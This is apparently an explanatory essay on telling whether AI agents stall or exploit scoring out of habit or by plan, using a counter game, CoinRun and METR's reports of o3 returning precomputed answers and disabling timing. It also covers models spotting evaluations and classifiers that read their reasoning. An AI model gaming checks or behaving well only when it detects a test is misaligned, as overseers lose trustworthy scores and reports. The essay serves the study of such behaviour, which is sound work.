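| Three counters, bonus | 10 | −1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Without the bonus, playing on would be as good as waiting if the agent could not lose, so the agent waited to avoid losing. With one counter left and a bonus, the agent could win immediately, so ruling out a loss changes nothing. If it were sure to get the bonuses anyway, taking the counter would be better than waiting, so it waited for the bonuses. With three counters and a bonus, neither guarantee alone would make playing on as good as waiting, so the agent intended both to collect the bonuses and to avoid losing.

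Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its action affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. If the designer's feelings have no effect on the reward, an agent that maximises only the reward cannot intend to defy the designer. The agent might know that the designer objects, but its intention does not depend on that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues also found a problem in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition of intending a particular result. They describe a recommendation program that does best when a user falls asleep with the app running, although it cannot influence whether that happens. Under the earlier definition, the program intends the user to fall asleep, because that is the best result possible under its policy. The newer definition avoids this conclusion.

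### If stalling no longer prevented the loss

Under these definitions, stalling no longer prevents a loss, because the agent will not lose even if it plays on. A tester could also make the loss unavoidable, for instance by having the software record a loss after 50 waits. Without discounting, waiting and playing on then both return −1, so waiting gains nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loss 50 steps away counts as about −0.61, so waiting is still better. An agent that keeps stalling after this change may therefore be acting from habit, or it may be postponing the loss because discounting makes a later loss count for less.

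In either version, an agent that does not discount may find two options equally good and keep waiting. In one proof, Ward and colleagues handle such ties by assuming that an agent chooses one policy over another only if it is strictly better. In an experiment, a tester could add a small reward for finishing the game, such as 0.1, to give an agent that no longer has a loss to avoid a reason to play.

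The calculations above assume that we know what the agent expects. At four counters, an agent may wait because its table gives both ways of playing a return of about −1. By those estimates, it waits to avoid a loss. In the actual game, taking one counter wins, so playing on is better than waiting even without a guarantee, and the game's actual outcomes don't explain the choice. The agent's estimates and the actual game give the same answer if the agent always finds the best policy, but many agents that stall don't always find it.

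In a version of the test that uses only behaviour, the tester guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, collected the coin instead, so it intended to get it.

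A trained table would do badly on this test. If the tester rules out the loss at three counters and stops the agent from learning, the table's entries stay the same and the agent keeps waiting, which means it did not intend to avoid the loss. If the agent can keep learning, the entries for playing will rise and it will eventually start to play, which suggests that it did intend to avoid the loss. The answer depends on whether "the agent" means the finished table or the table together with the algorithm that updates it.

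Playfun, the part of Murphy's Tetris system that chooses which buttons to press, could adapt immediately because it simulates the game before each choice. But if it intended anything, it was to keep certain values in the console's memory from falling, not to avoid losing as such.

The behavioural test can also give a wrong answer. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user already knew how. A more likely explanation is that the added sentence drew attention to the danger. A test of intention has to change the outcome without giving the model another reason to act differently.

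### What language models report about their exploits

A tester can ask a language model whether it knows its behaviour is unwanted, as METR did with OpenAI's o3 in 2025. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step the software needed to measure the running time. After o3 had produced this plan, METR asked ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

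On some other tasks where o3 had exploited the scoring, it reliably answered that its actions did match what users wanted. This makes the ten answers more informative, because o3 did not confess every time it was asked. It also means the result doesn't apply to every exploit. METR suggests that a model might reject cheating in general but see some tests as games where unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

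The question came after the plan, so the answers show that o3 could recognise the problem when asked, but not that it had considered the user's wishes beforehand. Changing the instructions is a better way to test whether ignorance was the cause. METR tried several additions to the prompt for another task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference. o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to exploit the scoring in 14 of the 20 runs. If o3 had just misunderstood what the user wanted, these instructions should have helped more.

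More recent models can respond very differently. In *CheatBench*, adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra. The reminder did not list the forbidden actions, so it could work only if the model could already tell which actions counted as cheating. Before the reminder, the model may have thought those actions were allowed, or it may not have considered whether they were.

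METR paid people according to their scores on the same kind of tests the models took, which gave them a reason to cheat, but it knows of only one case that resembled the models' behaviour. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did. People might have behaved more like the models if they had not been able to manipulate the clock.

A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. METR built a classifier to detect reasoning about exploits, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring examples and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning discussed exploits and found that it closely matched what o3 described in its output. This is good evidence that o3 knew how its exploits would raise its score, which is more than a game-playing agent's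 moves can show.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues advise caution in comparing such reasoning across models. After reinforcement learning, models more often mentioned exploitable features of their tasks, such as being able to score highly on the data-entry task without knowing what one of its parts was. The researchers could not tell whether these models thought about such features more often or only wrote those thoughts down more often. Many developers also release only summaries of a model's reasoning, or none of it.

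A system's words may not match its behaviour. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, once had to find a sentence about pizza toppings that testers had hidden among unrelated documents. It found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to see whether it was paying attention. It recognised the test but did not exploit it. The self-copying programs, by contrast, got past a test without producing any reasoning.

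Models that recognise a test may also behave better because of it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very occasionally wrote that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers treat this as a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argues that safety training reduced o3's exploits partly by teaching it to recognise such tests. If so, a model that avoids exploits during a test has shown that it knows what the testers want, but it may still use exploits elsewhere.

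Varying the amount of reasoning gives some evidence about whether exploits are habits or plans. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues reasoned that more time to think should make exploits rarer if they were instinctive and the models otherwise meant well, but more common if the models planned them. Exploits became somewhat more common overall as reasoning effort rose from low to high, but the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. In the sales task, more reasoning made the Claude models less likely to record invalid sales and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to. The same exploit may therefore be closer to a habit in one model and to a plan in another.

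### Tests that separate a habit from a plan

A tester can separate habit from understanding in a stalling agent by changing the game and watching what the agent does before it learns from the change, since habits also adapt with enough training. After OpenAI put walls around its hide-and-seek space, the hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at the right angle to force them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. They found this trick through further training, so it is not evidence that they had understood the purpose of their earlier tricks.

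The agent must also be able to find out about the change. A chess player who has not heard that draws now count as losses will still play for a draw in a bad position. A language model can get the new rule from its prompt, and a search program can calculate with the new score. A network that receives only the board as input has to learn about a new score by playing.

One test is to change the score for an unfinished counter game from 0 to −1.5. At three counters, a search program given the new score will play on and lose, because −1 is better than −1.5. The trained agent will wait as before. If it keeps learning with α = 0.1, its estimate for waiting will take 11 games to fall below −1. In chess, the equivalent test is to score a draw as a loss and see whether a losing program still repeats moves to get a draw.

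Disabling the pause should change a planning agent's behavior well before the point where it used to stall. In the earlier example with six counters and an opponent that sometimes makes a mistake, a good agent plays on at six and waits at three. If *wait* no longer works at three counters, playing on at six has a negative return on average, so an agent that plans ahead should wait at six instead. An agent acting from habit will still play on at six and discover the problem only at three.

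Something like this happened by accident in one of METR's programming tasks. Models often assumed that the test contained the answers and wrote code to read them, although it contained none. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like something the models had learned in training. One would expect this behavior from a habit, but a model with a deliberate plan and a false belief about the files would do the same.

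**Offering an unfamiliar way to stall.** The tester replaces *wait* with a command the agent has never used, such as *request a recount*, which also leaves the pile unchanged and does not pass the turn. An agent that understands how waiting protected it should use the new command when it is losing. But an agent that relies on a simple table could pass by accident, because new entries start at 0 and the entries for playing are at −1, so it would choose any new command. The tester also needs to add an unfamiliar command that does not stall, such as one that removes a counter, and describe both commands in a form the agent can use. Only an agent that considers what the commands do will consistently choose the recount.

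An agent could pass all three tests without knowing anything about its designers' wishes. Testing for that knowledge requires changing the wishes while keeping the scoring the same. One prompt could tell a language model that the organiser is happy for games to remain unfinished, and another that the organiser wants every game played to the end, with the same points for each result. If the model stalls less under the second prompt, it has used what it knows about the organiser. If it stalls equally often under both, the tester can ask it what the organiser wanted. A correct answer would show that the model stalled even though it knew, or could at least work out, that stalling was unwanted.
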